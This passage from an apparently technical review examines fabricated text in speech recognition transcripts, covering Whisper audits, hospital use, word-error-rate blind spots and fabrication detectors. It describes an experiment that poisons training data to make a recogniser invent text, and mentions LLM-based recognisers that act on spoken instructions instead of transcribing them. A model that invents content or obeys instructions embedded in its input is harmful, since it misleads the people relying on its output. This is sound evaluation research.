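The median is even less sensitive. If 1% of utterances gain a fabrication, the median utterance WER shifts by at most about one percentile, and making the fabrications ten times longer doesn't shift it further. A high percentile, such as the 99th, responds more strongly but still can't separate fabrications from other failures, because a noisy clip full of misheard words can have an equally high WER. On the clips that Barański and colleagues selected, the WERs of utterances with and without fabrications overlapped heavily, and only very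 long insertions stood out.

Pooling groups of speakers further dilutes the effect of fabrications on the average error rate. Of the 56 cases that Mei and colleagues confirmed, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. The table applies the twelve-word assumption to each group separately.

| Study and group | Segments with a fabrication | Words per segment | Added to pooled WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, aphasia | 92 of 5,335 | 12 | 1.7 points |
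| Koenecke and colleagues, no aphasia | 95 of 7,805 | 16 | 0.9 points |
| Mei and colleagues, aphasia | 53 of 4,342 | 27 | 0.5 points |
| Mei and colleagues, no aphasia | 3 of 1,843 | 100 | 0.02 points |

In the data from Mei and colleagues, speakers without aphasia supplied 30% of the segments but 61% of the words, because they spoke at greater length. A pooled WER therefore gives most weight to the group with almost no fabrications. Fabrications in the transcripts of speakers with aphasia add 0.2 points to the pooled WER and 0.5 points to the WER for those speakers alone. Even the larger figure is only a tenth of the five-point difference between the services on the same speech.

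## Evidence that systems with similar error rates differ in fabrication

Speech recognition systems with nearly the same word error rate (WER) can fabricate at different rates. On one set of meeting recordings, two models had WERs of 24.1% and 24.2%, but a language model labelled 15.8% of the first model's transcripts as hallucinations and 8.0% of the second's. Further evidence comes from an experiment with deliberately corrupted training data and from two audits that compared Whisper with competing commercial systems. All of these comparisons have weaknesses. When systems differ a lot in WER, the one with the higher WER usually fabricates more.

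### Training a recogniser to fabricate

Frieske and Shi trained five copies of the same model on about 104,000 audiobook utterances with the correct text. Four of the copies also each learned from 10,000 recordings with the wrong text. For the "unique-unique" copy, every extra recording was different and came with a different unrelated sentence. For the other three, the recordings, the sentences or both repeated.

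They then tried to provoke fabrications. They took utterances that a copy had transcribed reasonably well, added a burst of random noise before the speech (one second worked best), and ran the copy again. They counted a new output as a fabrication if it passed their thresholds for fluent text unrelated to the reference.

| Wrong pairs in the training data | Mean WER without noise | Effect of adding noise |
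|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 11.4% | Fabrications about the same |
| Repeated recordings, varied sentences | 12.2% | No rise in fabrications reported |
| Varied recordings, varied sentences (unique-unique) | 13.9% | More fabrications |
| Ten wrong pairs, repeated | 15.4% | More loops |
| Varied recordings, repeated sentences | 27.4% | Many fabrications with or without noise |

The last copy mostly reproduced the sentences it had been trained on repeatedly. The unique-unique copy generated new text and only sometimes reused a name or term from its training data.

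Frieske and Shi's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that WER cannot be used to distinguish a model that hallucinates from one that doesn't. The unique-unique copy had a WER 2.5 points above the baseline's, or about 22% more errors. That 2.5-point difference is four times the gap between first and tenth place on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March, so anyone choosing by WER would have picked the baseline. Frieske and Shi do not report more fabrications for the copy whose WER, 12.2%, was closest to the baseline's.

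The pair in the middle of the table is a better example. The copy trained on ten repeated pairs had a higher WER than the unique-unique copy but was less likely to invent text. Its typical failure under noise was to repeat words that someone had actually said. A buyer worried about fabrication who chose by WER would therefore pick the wrong model.

The experiment has other limits. The WERs come from recordings without added noise, and the copies' WERs may have differed more on the noisy ones. The WERs in the table are also for copies with half as many wrong pairs as the later ones. Fabrications made up only 1% to 2% of outputs for most of those first copies, so Frieske and Shi doubled the number of wrong pairs to get clearer patterns. They plot the rise in fabrications as curves without giving counts, so its size is hard to judge. In the later test by Atwany and colleagues, their thresholds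 for detecting fabrications agreed with a human annotator no better than chance.

The same noise was too weak to trigger fabrications on Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection whose recordings are already noisy. Still, the copies shared a design and most of their data, so the wrong pairs must have caused the difference between them.

### Whisper and its commercial rivals

The two audits of Whisper come from the same five researchers and use the same archive of interviews, so they are not independent. The first, by Koenecke and colleagues, covered 437 people and almost 40 hours of speech, which the team cut into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds. They sent each segment to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

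The researchers looked for fabrications by running Whisper twice on the same audio. Invented text tends to change between runs, even with the randomness setting at zero, while text the speaker really said tends to stay the same. They then checked the suspicious segments by hand and confirmed fabrications in 187, or 1.4% of all segments.

Those segments produced 312 fabricated transcripts over the two runs. The researchers sorted the invented text by the harm it might do:

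| Type of harm | Share of fabricated transcripts | Example of invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | "he killed a number of people" |
| False names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | "What kind of handicap did she have?" |
| False authority | 8% | "Thanks for watching and Electric Unicorn" |
| At least one of these | 38% | |

The first example followed a remark about a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Across both runs, 38% of fabrications were potentially harmful, or about one transcript in 220. The researchers judged only the text and did not follow anyone who had relied on it, so they did not measure actual harm. Some of the false-authority cases, such as a stray thank-you to viewers, would probably do little damage in most settings.

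*Careless Whisper* tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI on 187 audio segments and found no comparable fabrications. But the segments were chosen because Whisper had failed on them, and the other services might fail on different recordings.

A fairer comparison treats the 187 segments as a small sample of ordinary test material. Whisper fabricated on about 1.2% of segments per run. A rival that fabricated equally often, but on unrelated segments, would still have about an 11% chance of transcribing all 187 without a fabrication, so the result is weak evidence about any one service. Counting Google's two systems separately, however, six rival systems produced 1,122 transcripts without a fabrication. This would be extremely unlikely if all six had been as prone to fabrication as Whisper and had failed independently. Rivals as a group therefore probably did fabricate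 less than Whisper in 2023 and early 2024.

Koenecke and colleagues did not publish word error rates for the competing systems, so their audit alone cannot show that systems with similar error rates differ in fabrication. Mei and colleagues provide those rates. They collected transcripts from six services in October 2023, using longer segments from the same archive.

| Service | WER, speakers with aphasia | WER, other speakers | Segments with a confirmed fabrication |
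|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 12% | 6% | None found |
| Google Chirp | 13% | 7% | None found |
| OpenAI Whisper | 14% | 6% | 56 |
| Amazon | 16% | 8% | None found |
| AssemblyAI | 17% | 8% | None found |
| Microsoft | 17% | 9% | None found |

Whisper ranked third on speakers with aphasia and shared the lowest rounded word error rate on speakers without it. Amazon, Microsoft and AssemblyAI all made more errors. A buyer who saw only the first two columns would have no reason to suspect that Whisper was the only service whose transcripts were found to contain invented text.

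But the team checked Whisper more thoroughly than the other five services. For Whisper, it listened to the suspicious files among the 1,198 it reviewed by hand and discarded any text that the sounds on the recording could explain. For the others, it only spot-checked files with similar warning signs. The 56 cases, or 0.9% of segments, are a minimum for Whisper. The zeros for the other services are weaker evidence, because spot checks could easily have missed fabrications that occurred once in a thousand segments.

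The rate of 0.9% also looks closer to the earlier 1.4% than it really is. In 35 of the 56 files, Whisper had written text in a language other than English, which Koenecke and colleagues had left out of their count. Without those files, 21 remain, about 0.3% of segments. Sixteen files contained video captions or website text, four had repeated phrases and two had plausible continuations of what the speaker was saying. (These add up to 57 because at least one file fell into two groups.)

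The type of fabrication affects how worrying the difference between services is. A reader would notice a paragraph of Chinese in the middle of an English interview. Plausible continuations are more dangerous because a reader could miss them, but Mei and colleagues confirmed only two.

### Which speakers get the fabrications

In the first audit, Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Chance alone would produce such a difference about 2% of the time. The gap was slightly wider, 1.8% versus 1.1%, when Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics.

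The gap was much larger in the second audit. Mei and colleagues confirmed fabrications in 1.2% of segments from speakers with aphasia and under 0.2% of control segments. The control segments were almost four times as long in words, so counting per word would widen the gap. The two audits counted different things, and wrong-language output may be especially common with aphasic speech. Chance could also play a part, because the control group had only three cases.

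Pauses are a likely reason for the gap. In the first audit, stretches without a voice took up 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, though, the share was only slightly higher in segments with fabrications than in segments without them (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group), so pauses don't predict well which segments will contain fabrications.

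Both teams used logistic regression to try to separate the effect of pauses from that of aphasia. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. A coefficient *b* means that one extra unit of a factor multiplies the odds by e^b.

| Factor | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten percentage points more silence or noise | Odds × 1.1 | Odds × 1.2 |
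| Having aphasia | Odds × 1.4 | Odds × 4.5 |

The aphasia figure from the first audit is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The figure from the second audit easily is, but it comes from a model with 13 factors and only 56 fabrications, so its exact size is not very reliable. Aphasia may still have an effect beyond that of pauses, for instance because broken-off sentences give Whisper less information.

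In February 2024, Mei and colleagues also tested Whisper on 241 recordings and seven altered versions of each, made by adding silence or noise or cutting the speaker off. Of the 1,928 resulting transcripts, 150 (7.8%) contained fabrications. Noise throughout the recording significantly increased the number of fabrications, as did cutting the audio early, which mostly made Whisper predict the next word or two. Ten seconds of silence at the start had no significant effect. There were 85 fabrications for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the control group, but the difference was not significant under any single treatment.

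Breaking WER down by group reveals some of what the overall figure hides. Whisper had the third-lowest WER of the six services for people with anomic aphasia, a mild form in which speech stays fluent, but the highest for people with global aphasia, the most severe form. In the second audit's regression, the odds of a fabrication were also about four times higher for global than for anomic aphasia, although only 97 recordings came from speakers with the global form. An auditor who looked only at WER for that group would have had reason to suspect Whisper without counting fabrications.

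### Seventeen models on the same recordings

Atwany and colleagues made the broadest comparison, and the only one that searched every system equally hard. They took 1,000 random utterances from each set of recordings, ran the models with default settings and had GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, compare each output with the reference transcript. The result is what they call the hallucination error rate (HER):

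HER = outputs labelled as hallucinations / all outputs

HER counts utterances and WER counts words, so either can be larger. The main table covers 17 models and 13 sets of recordings and contains many pairs of models with similar WERs.

| Recordings | Model | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings (AMI) | Whisper large-v2 | 24.1% | 15.8% |
| | Distil-Whisper small | 24.2% | 8.0% |
| YouTube conversation (SLUE-VoxCeleb) | Whisper tiny | 22.5% | 12.3% |
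| | HuBERT | 21.3% | 2.4% |
| Earnings calls (SPGISpeech) | Qwen2-Audio | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| | Distil-Whisper small | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Accented speech (GLOBE) | Qwen2-Audio | 23.3% | 7.0% |
| | HuBERT | 23.4% | 7.1% |

Distil-Whisper is a family of smaller models trained on Whisper's transcripts. HuBERT is an encoder-only model, so it has no decoder to generate text, and Qwen2-Audio combines an audio encoder with a large language model. The earnings-call pair is probably the most relevant to a buyer, since its WERs are close to those of leading systems. The last pair shows that models with equal WERs can also have equal HERs.

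Sampling error can't explain the 7.8-point gap on meetings, because the margin of error with 1,000 utterances per model is about 3 points. Selection is a bigger concern. Seventeen models make 136 possible pairs on each set of recordings, and anyone who looks through that many will find some striking ones.

Comparing all the models with similar scores avoids this problem. On the meeting recordings, ten models had WERs between 22.1% and 24.5%, but their HERs ranged from 8.0% to 15.8%. The rank correlation between the two measures was about zero among these ten, so a buyer could not have used WER to tell which of them fabricated less. Across all 17 models, whose WERs ranged from 22% to 127%, the rank correlation was 0.77, so WER does help identify which models fabricate more when their WERs are far apart.

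That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On the YouTube clips, the eleven models in the Whisper family had WERs from 15.4% to 22.5%, and those with higher WERs generally had higher HERs (a rank correlation of 0.83). HuBERT is the outlier on those clips. Its design may explain why, but on the meetings its HER was 29.5%, higher than Whisper tiny's 26.3%. Distil-Whisper small isn't reliably better either. On air traffic control recordings its HER was 41.6%, twice that of Whisper large-v2.

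WER and HER both generally rise as recordings become less like the audiobooks of LibriSpeech. Atwany and colleagues measured this difference from the models' internal representations of the audio and report a correlation of 0.91 between it and HER. Low WERs go with fairly low HERs in their table, although they warn that a low WER may conceal dangerous hallucinations. No result with a WER of 5% or less has an HER above 3.7%, which could still mean dozens of bad transcripts in every thousand.

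A high WER can also exaggerate how much a system fabricates. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 65.3% on air traffic control and 32.4% on recordings made in people's homes, but its HERs were close, at 17.6% and 15.8%. Much of the extra WER came from differences in number format, such as "23" where the reference had "two three".

The main weakness is that the judge is told to count "meaningful contradictions" as well as invented content, so a misheard word that reverses the meaning of a sentence can qualify. This definition is broader than fabrication, which partly explains why HERs of 10% or more are common here when the audits of Whisper found about 1%. On recordings that the researchers had altered to mislead recognisers, the judge labelled every one of HuBERT's outputs a hallucination. It was probably counting badly garbled text, since a model without a text-generating decoder seems unlikely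 to have produced a fluent invention every time. So an HER of 15.8% shouldn't be read as 158 fabrications per thousand.

The comparison between models is still valid if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on all of them. This is plausible for Whisper large-v2 and Distil-Whisper small, which are closely related. It is less safe to assume for Whisper tiny and HuBERT, because a judge given only text might classify a fluent wrong word as a fabrication and a misspelled one as a mishearing.

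### Use in hospitals

Doctors were already relying on Whisper when these studies appeared. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits, according to the investigation, which the Pulitzer Center carries as *Researchers Say an AI-Powered Transcription Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024). OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Hilke Schellmann, one of the investigation's two reporters, also co-wrote both audits.

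Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language and told the reporters that it knew about the problem. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but the tool erased the original audio for what the company called "data safety reasons", so they could not check a doubtful sentence against the recording. They might miss a fabrication like one from the interview recordings, in which Whisper had a speaker taking "hyperactivated antibiotics", a drug that doesn't exist. In another, a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they were Black.

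The reporters heard much higher figures than the audits found. A researcher studying public meetings found fabrications in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000. These anecdotes don't necessarily conflict with a rate of about 1%, because the audits counted short segments. If 1.2% of ten-second segments contain a fabrication and fabrications occur independently, an hour-long recording has a 99% chance of containing at least one. In practice fabrications probably cluster in difficult recordings, which would lower that chance.

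The investigation does not give an error rate for Nabla's tool or identify a patient harmed by a fabrication. The reporters noted that confidentiality makes it hard to know how patients are affected.

### Newer systems

Whisper improved soon after the first audit. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 problem segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced fabrications, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Some drop was inevitable because fabrications vary between runs. But the segments had produced 312 fabricated transcripts over the two earlier runs, which means that 125 had produced fabrications both times and 62 only once. If Whisper had not changed, a third run would probably have produced well over a hundred. The researchers credit an update to Whisper in late November, a few weeks after Mei and colleagues had collected their transcripts.

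The overall rate in December is less certain. A fresh sample of 250 segments contained one new fabrication, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2%. The experiment with altered recordings in February 2024 shows that Whisper could still be made to fabricate text.

Zolkepli describes Whisper as still the default open speech recogniser in September 2026. In his tests on 58 languages, Whisper large-v3 got about 7.5% of characters wrong in the typical language.

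Hallucination is no longer a problem specific to OpenAI, though Koenecke and colleagues believed in 2024 that it "currently" was. Barański and colleagues found fabrications from all seven models they tested on difficult earnings calls, including models from other companies. *HalluAudio* (2026), a test of general-purpose models that accept audio, includes a question about what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal reported a request to "subscribe for more videos!" Of the eleven models listed, only Step-Audio-2-mini correctly reported white noise. This is a single example with a leading question, and these are chat models, not dedicated transcription services. But Google and Microsoft were among the companies whose services had appeared free of fabrication in the audits.

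Many newer recognisers use a large language model to write the transcript, which has brought other failures. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* lists "instruction execution" among the patterns it found in four such systems. In this pattern, the system acts on an instruction when it should be transcribing.

Measured rates for these systems vary enormously with the recordings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) and *NIM4-ASR* (2026), which each present a new recogniser, report the following for existing ones:

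| System | English | Mandarin | Dialect | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-ASR-nano | 0.014% | 0.018% | 0.217% | 0.397% |
| GLM-ASR-nano | 0.014% | 0.030% | 0.201% | 0.315% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 0.014% | 0.018% | 0.120% | 0.345% |
| FireRedASR-LLM | 0.014% | 0.053% | 0.228% | 0.324% |
| FireRedASR2S-LLM | 0.014% | 0.165% | 0.298% | 0.335% |

All five systems have the same rate on English, 0.014%. That is one output in about 7,000, so the identical figures may come from a single awkward recording or a faulty reference. On Mandarin the highest rate is nine times the lowest, so an English-only test would miss differences that matter to other users. These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher ones from Barański and colleagues, who chose difficult clips and had people mark even single invented words.

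The main figure for OpenAI's newer services comes from the company itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* reports OpenAI's claim that the December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produces 89% fewer hallucinations than whisper-1, its older Whisper service. If whisper-1 still fabricated on 1.2% of short segments, the newer model would fabricate on about one in 760. However, the claim doesn't include whisper-1's hallucination rate, and the percentage reduction means little without it.

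Public comparisons of commercial services still mostly report WER. In a 2026 ranking that is now out of date, The Decoder gave WERs of 2.3% for ElevenLabs, 2.9% for Google and 3.0% for Mistral, but no fabrication rates. The audit by Mei and colleagues appeared in June 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, and Google has since replaced the model they tested. No independent audit seems to report both WER and fabrication rates for the current versions of these services.

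## Counting fabrications directly

The simplest way to keep an average from hiding fabrications is to count them and report their rate beside word error rate (WER), as Mei and colleagues recommend. But published fabrication rates for one model, Whisper large-v3, range from 0.3% to 100%, because researchers count different things on different recordings. Fabrications are also so rare in transcripts of ordinary speech that an inaccurate detector or a small test set can make the measured rate several times too high or too low.

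### Choosing a unit

The most common measure is the share of utterances that contain at least one fabrication. Both audits of Whisper use it, and so do Atwany and colleagues. It is easy to understand, but it depends on utterance length, and an utterance with one invented word counts the same as one with three invented sentences.

The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison. In the audit by Koenecke and colleagues, segments from speakers with aphasia lasted 15.5 seconds on average and held 12 words. Segments from the control group lasted 7.8 seconds and held 16. The same counts of affected segments then give these rates:

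| Unit | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of segments | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Transcripts of speakers with aphasia had more fabrications per segment and per word, but fewer per hour because these speakers talked more slowly. The rate per word is probably the most useful to someone reading the transcripts, since it shows how much text they can expect to read before reaching an invented passage.

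In *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR*, AssemblyAI proposes three rates per hour of audio. Each counts runs of N or more consecutive errors:

- The fabrication rate counts runs of insertions or substitutions.
- The omission rate counts runs of deletions.
- The hallucination rate counts runs of errors of any kind.

A scorer can compute all three from the alignment it already has for WER, without a human or a language model to judge the output. AssemblyAI tried them on 146 hours of English speech with N set to 5. Its own model, Universal-1, had 41% fewer fabrication runs than Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Canary-1B, which had similar numbers. On largely the same recordings, its average WER was only about a tenth lower than Whisper's (7.6% against 8.4%). The gap in fabrication runs was wider for long runs, exceeding 50% for those of nine or more words.

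AssemblyAI designed the measure, chose the recordings and sells a product built on the winning model, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Not every result favoured the company, however, as Universal-1 had 10% more omission runs than Canary-1B at N = 5.

Another measure counts individual words. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (Das, Laskar and colleagues, 2026) defines a "hallucination error rate" as the number of output words that align with no reference word, divided by the number of reference words. Atwany and colleagues use the same name and abbreviation for a share of utterances.

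The hallucination error rate defined by Das and colleagues is in effect an insertion rate. Before they trained it further, the small version of Whisper got every word of their Assamese test set wrong, so substitutions and deletions contributed exactly 100 points to its WER of 201.27%. Insertions contributed the other 101.27 points, which matches the reported hallucination error rate of 101.27%. Dividing the insertions by the length of the output instead of the reference transcript gives 55.52%. Some of the outputs were recognisable renderings of the speech in Hindi script, so they had a basis in the audio.

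Four outputs from earlier studies show what each measure would count:

| Output | Run of 5+ insertions or substitutions | Run of 5+ errors of any kind | Extra words / reference words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's my daughter", added to a sentence | No | No | 15% |
| Cinderella's arrival at the ball, repeated | Yes | Yes | 71% |
| "What about Erasmus?" for "probably i i had asthma" | No | Yes | 0% |
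| A passage about Annabel for a remark about Captain Lake | Yes | Yes | 183% |

Neither count of runs includes the invented daughter, because the sentence is three words long. "What about Erasmus?" scores zero on the word-based rate because it is shorter than the speech it replaced. A lower N would catch the daughter, but also many ordinary mishearings.

### Recordings without speech

On recordings without speech, nobody has to judge which words are invented, but the measured rate still depends on what counts as text. These are rates for Whisper large-v3:

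| Recordings | What counts as a fabrication | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 301,317 sounds, mostly from AudioSet | Any letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| 200 clips from AudioSet | Any text | 100% |
| The same 200 clips | Ten or more characters | 35% |
| UrbanSound8K | Any text | 98.0% |
| UrbanSound8K | Any text left after cleaning | 89.2% |

AudioSet is a collection of sounds from YouTube, and UrbanSound8K contains city noises such as drilling and sirens. The top row comes from the 2025 experiments by Barański and colleagues, the AudioSet figures from AssemblyAI, and the UrbanSound8K figures from *AURA*. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for Whisper large-v3 and 72.6% for Whisper small on its own non-speech test set.

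Much of the spread comes from punctuation. AssemblyAI found that Whisper's typical output on these clips was three characters long and often just special symbols. Canary-1B also produced text for every AudioSet clip, but only 1.5% of its outputs reached ten characters, compared with 35% for Whisper. Counting any text as a fabrication would give the two models the same score.

The fabrication rate also depends on clip length. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to set lengths, and Whisper produced words on 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper produced words on about 41% of 8,272 other clips that were all ten seconds long, compared with 12% of the 200 sounds at that length.

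A system that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on all these tests. *AURA* reports that one adapted version of Whisper large-v3 wrote words on under 1% of the UrbanSound8K clips after 25 passes through non-speech training data, but its WER on audiobooks had risen from 1.9% to 15.2%. *AURA*'s proposed method brought the UrbanSound8K rate down to 4.4% in five passes and left the WER at 2.1%. A non-speech rate therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of accuracy on speech.

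Standard speech tests often leave out recordings with no reference text. In the full test set of TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, 314 of the 1,469 segments have no reference text, and the usual scoring rules discard them. *AURA* kept them, and Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% when they were excluded. Most of the difference must come from text that Whisper wrote where the reference had none, although some of those segments may contain speech that nobody transcribed.

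### HALAS

Real speech is harder to score because someone has to decide which words have no basis in the audio. For HALAS, Barański and colleagues had people check transcripts from seven leading models. Each model transcribed the same 119 hours of company earnings calls in English, divided into 57,390 segments, with speakers from 27 countries. The researchers then sent the segments where the seven transcripts disagreed most to ten paid annotators.

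Two annotators listened to the audio and marked the invented words in each transcript, and a third settled any differences. Their initial agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators excluded segments that had no speech, had people talking over each other, or were mostly in another language, which left 3,611 clips.

| Model | Clips with a fabrication | WER | Share of fabrications from the model's ten commonest phrases |
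|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |

CrisperWhisper, a modified version of large-v2, had the lowest fabrication rate but only the third-lowest WER. Canary-1B-Flash had by far the highest WER and a middling fabrication rate. Loops probably explain much of that, since it looped on 3.1% of clips and no other model did so on more than 1.3%. (The published count for large-v2, 1,518 clips, corresponds to 42.0% and not 43.8%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

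None of these rates describes ordinary use, because the researchers picked clips that were likely to cause errors. Those clips make up about 6% of the collection. Whisper large-v3 fabricated on 858 of them, so its fabrication rate across all 57,390 segments of these calls is at least about 1.5%.

The selection may also have favoured the Whisper models, which make up four of the seven and tend to invent the same phrases. A segment was selected when the models' transcripts of it disagreed, so a stock phrase that several models invented was less likely to be included.

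HALAS also allows a direct test of whether WER can reveal fabrications. The WERs of clips with and without fabrications overlap heavily. Barański and colleagues measured the overlap with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen clip with a fabrication scores worse than a randomly chosen clip without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Most of the metrics they tried had AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8 across the seven models. Character error rate and SeMaScore, a meaning-based metric, did slightly better, at about 0.81. Perplexity and the length of the output relative to the reference reached no more than 0.62, which suggests that many fabrications are short and fluent.

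On Whisper large-v3 alone, WER did about as well as the more elaborate metrics. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.81 for WER and 0.82 for BERTScore, a meaning-based metric. WER therefore contains some information about fabrication, but when a clip with a fabrication is paired with a clean one, the clean clip has the higher WER about one time in five.

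Finally, the researchers had GPT-4o mini grade the severity of each fabrication five times and used the most frequent grade. Canary-1B and Parakeet fabricated on almost the same share of clips, but more than 38% of Canary's fabrications were severe, while Parakeet's were mostly minor. A fabrication rate can hide differences in severity, much as WER does. The grades agreed well across the five rounds, so the model was consistent, but this doesn't show that people would grade the cases the same way.

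### How good are automatic detectors?

Listening to thousands of clips is expensive, so researchers would like software to do the counting. Barański and colleagues tested several detectors on Whisper large-v3's transcripts of 745 HALAS clips. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of fabrications that it flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

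| Detector | Needs a reference transcript | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Whisper's internal state, one layer | No | 57.8% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| Seven text metrics combined | Yes | 48.7% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| Whisper's internal state, three layers | No | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.1% |

Detectors that read Whisper's internal state did better than the two language models, even though the language models had the correct transcript.

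Jasiński and colleagues improved on these results. They raised the F1 of a language-model detector to 58.7% by switching to the newer Gemini 3 Flash, giving the model a list of Whisper's stock phrases and adding ten worked examples. Their best detector combined text metrics with Whisper's internal state and reached an F1 of 68.3%, with 71.0% precision and 65.7% recall.

Without a reference transcript, which nobody has in everyday use, F1 fell to 32.8% for the language model and 37.7% for the text metrics. The detector that used only Whisper's internal state needed no reference and scored 62.1%, but it requires access to the model itself. A detector built on Whisper's own confidence measures scored 23.6%.

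Short fabrications are the hardest to catch. Detectors of all three kinds missed 12% of the fabrications, almost all of them single words such as "was" or "the". Many of these are harmless, so recall may be higher for serious fabrications than overall, but neither study reports it separately.

### The base-rate problem

The detector's 30% precision depends on how common fabrications are in the test. Its precision would be far lower on ordinary recordings, where fabrications are rarer. Calculating how much lower requires its false-positive rate, the share of clean transcripts that it wrongly flags. Barański and colleagues do not give this rate for GPT-4o mini, but it can be calculated from the figures they do give.

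Let π be the share of test clips with a fabrication. With a recall of 62.6%, the detector correctly flags 0.626π of the clips and misses 0.374π. With a precision of 30.1%, each correct flag comes with 0.699/0.301 = 2.32 false ones, so false flags make up 1.454π. The detector's accuracy was 71.7%, so false flags and misses together make up 28.3%:

1.454π + 0.374π = 0.283, so π = 0.155

false-positive rate = 1.454 × 0.155 / (1 − 0.155) ≈ 27%

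Given this value of π, a detector that never flagged anything would be right on about 84.5% of these clips, which is more accurate than GPT-4o mini and as accurate as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Now suppose that someone runs GPT-4o mini on 10,000 ordinary utterances, of which 1% contain a fabrication:

| | Fabrication | No fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 2,640 | 2,703 |
| Not flagged | 37 | 7,260 | 7,297 |
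| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,703 flags, 63 are correct, about 2%. Reporting the share of flagged utterances as the fabrication rate would give 27% when the true rate is 1%. The best detector from Jasiński and colleagues has an implied false-positive rate of about 5%, and about 12% of its flags would be correct in the same situation.

### Correcting the estimate

If recall R and the false-positive rate f are known, the true rate can be worked out from the share of utterances flagged, q. Flags come from both kinds of transcript, so

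q = Rπ + f(1 − π)

and therefore

π = (q − f) / (R − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. In the example, q is 27.03%, f is 26.67% and R is 62.6%, so the correction recovers the true rate of 1%.

Because q and f are almost equal, a small error in f ruins the estimate. If the real false-positive rate on the new recordings were 25%, the formula would give a fabrication rate of about −4%. The HALAS test contained only about 630 clean transcripts, so sampling error alone leaves f uncertain by 3.5 percentage points either way. That makes the corrected rate uncertain by nearly ten points, which is too much to measure a rate near 1%.

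The false-positive rate is also likely to be much lower on ordinary recordings. The clean transcripts in HALAS come from difficult audio and are full of misheard words, which a detector can easily mistake for inventions. Most transcripts of clear speech contain few or no errors, so a detector has fewer chances to make that mistake.

Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which flagged only 0.3% of Whisper large-v3's audiobook transcripts as containing fabrications. That 0.3% includes any false flags, so the false-positive rate on those transcripts can't have been much above 0.3%. With a rate that low, about two thirds of the flags would be correct if 1% of transcripts contained fabrications. On meeting recordings, the model flagged 10.1% of the same system's transcripts, so the false-positive rate there could be anywhere up to about 10%.

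An auditor therefore needs to measure the detector's errors on the same kind of audio as the audit itself. The most reliable way is to have people listen to a random sample of the flagged utterances and a random sample of the rest. The fabrication rate is then

π = q × (share of flagged utterances with a fabrication) + (1 − q) × (share of unflagged utterances with a fabrication)

This formula does not rely on error rates from another dataset, but it still requires a lot of listening to unflagged utterances. In the example above, only 37 of the 7,297 unflagged utterances contain a fabrication, so a sample of 300 would contain one or two. Mei and colleagues listened only to files with suspicious scores, which takes much less time but gives a minimum rather than an estimate.

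### How many recordings are enough?

Even a perfect detector needs a large test set. Suppose a system transcribes n utterances without a single fabrication. The highest true rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

Zero fabrications in 300 utterances shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. The new workplace test on the Open ASR Leaderboard has 300 recordings. A system that fabricates on 1% of recordings would have about a 5% chance of producing no fabrications on that test.

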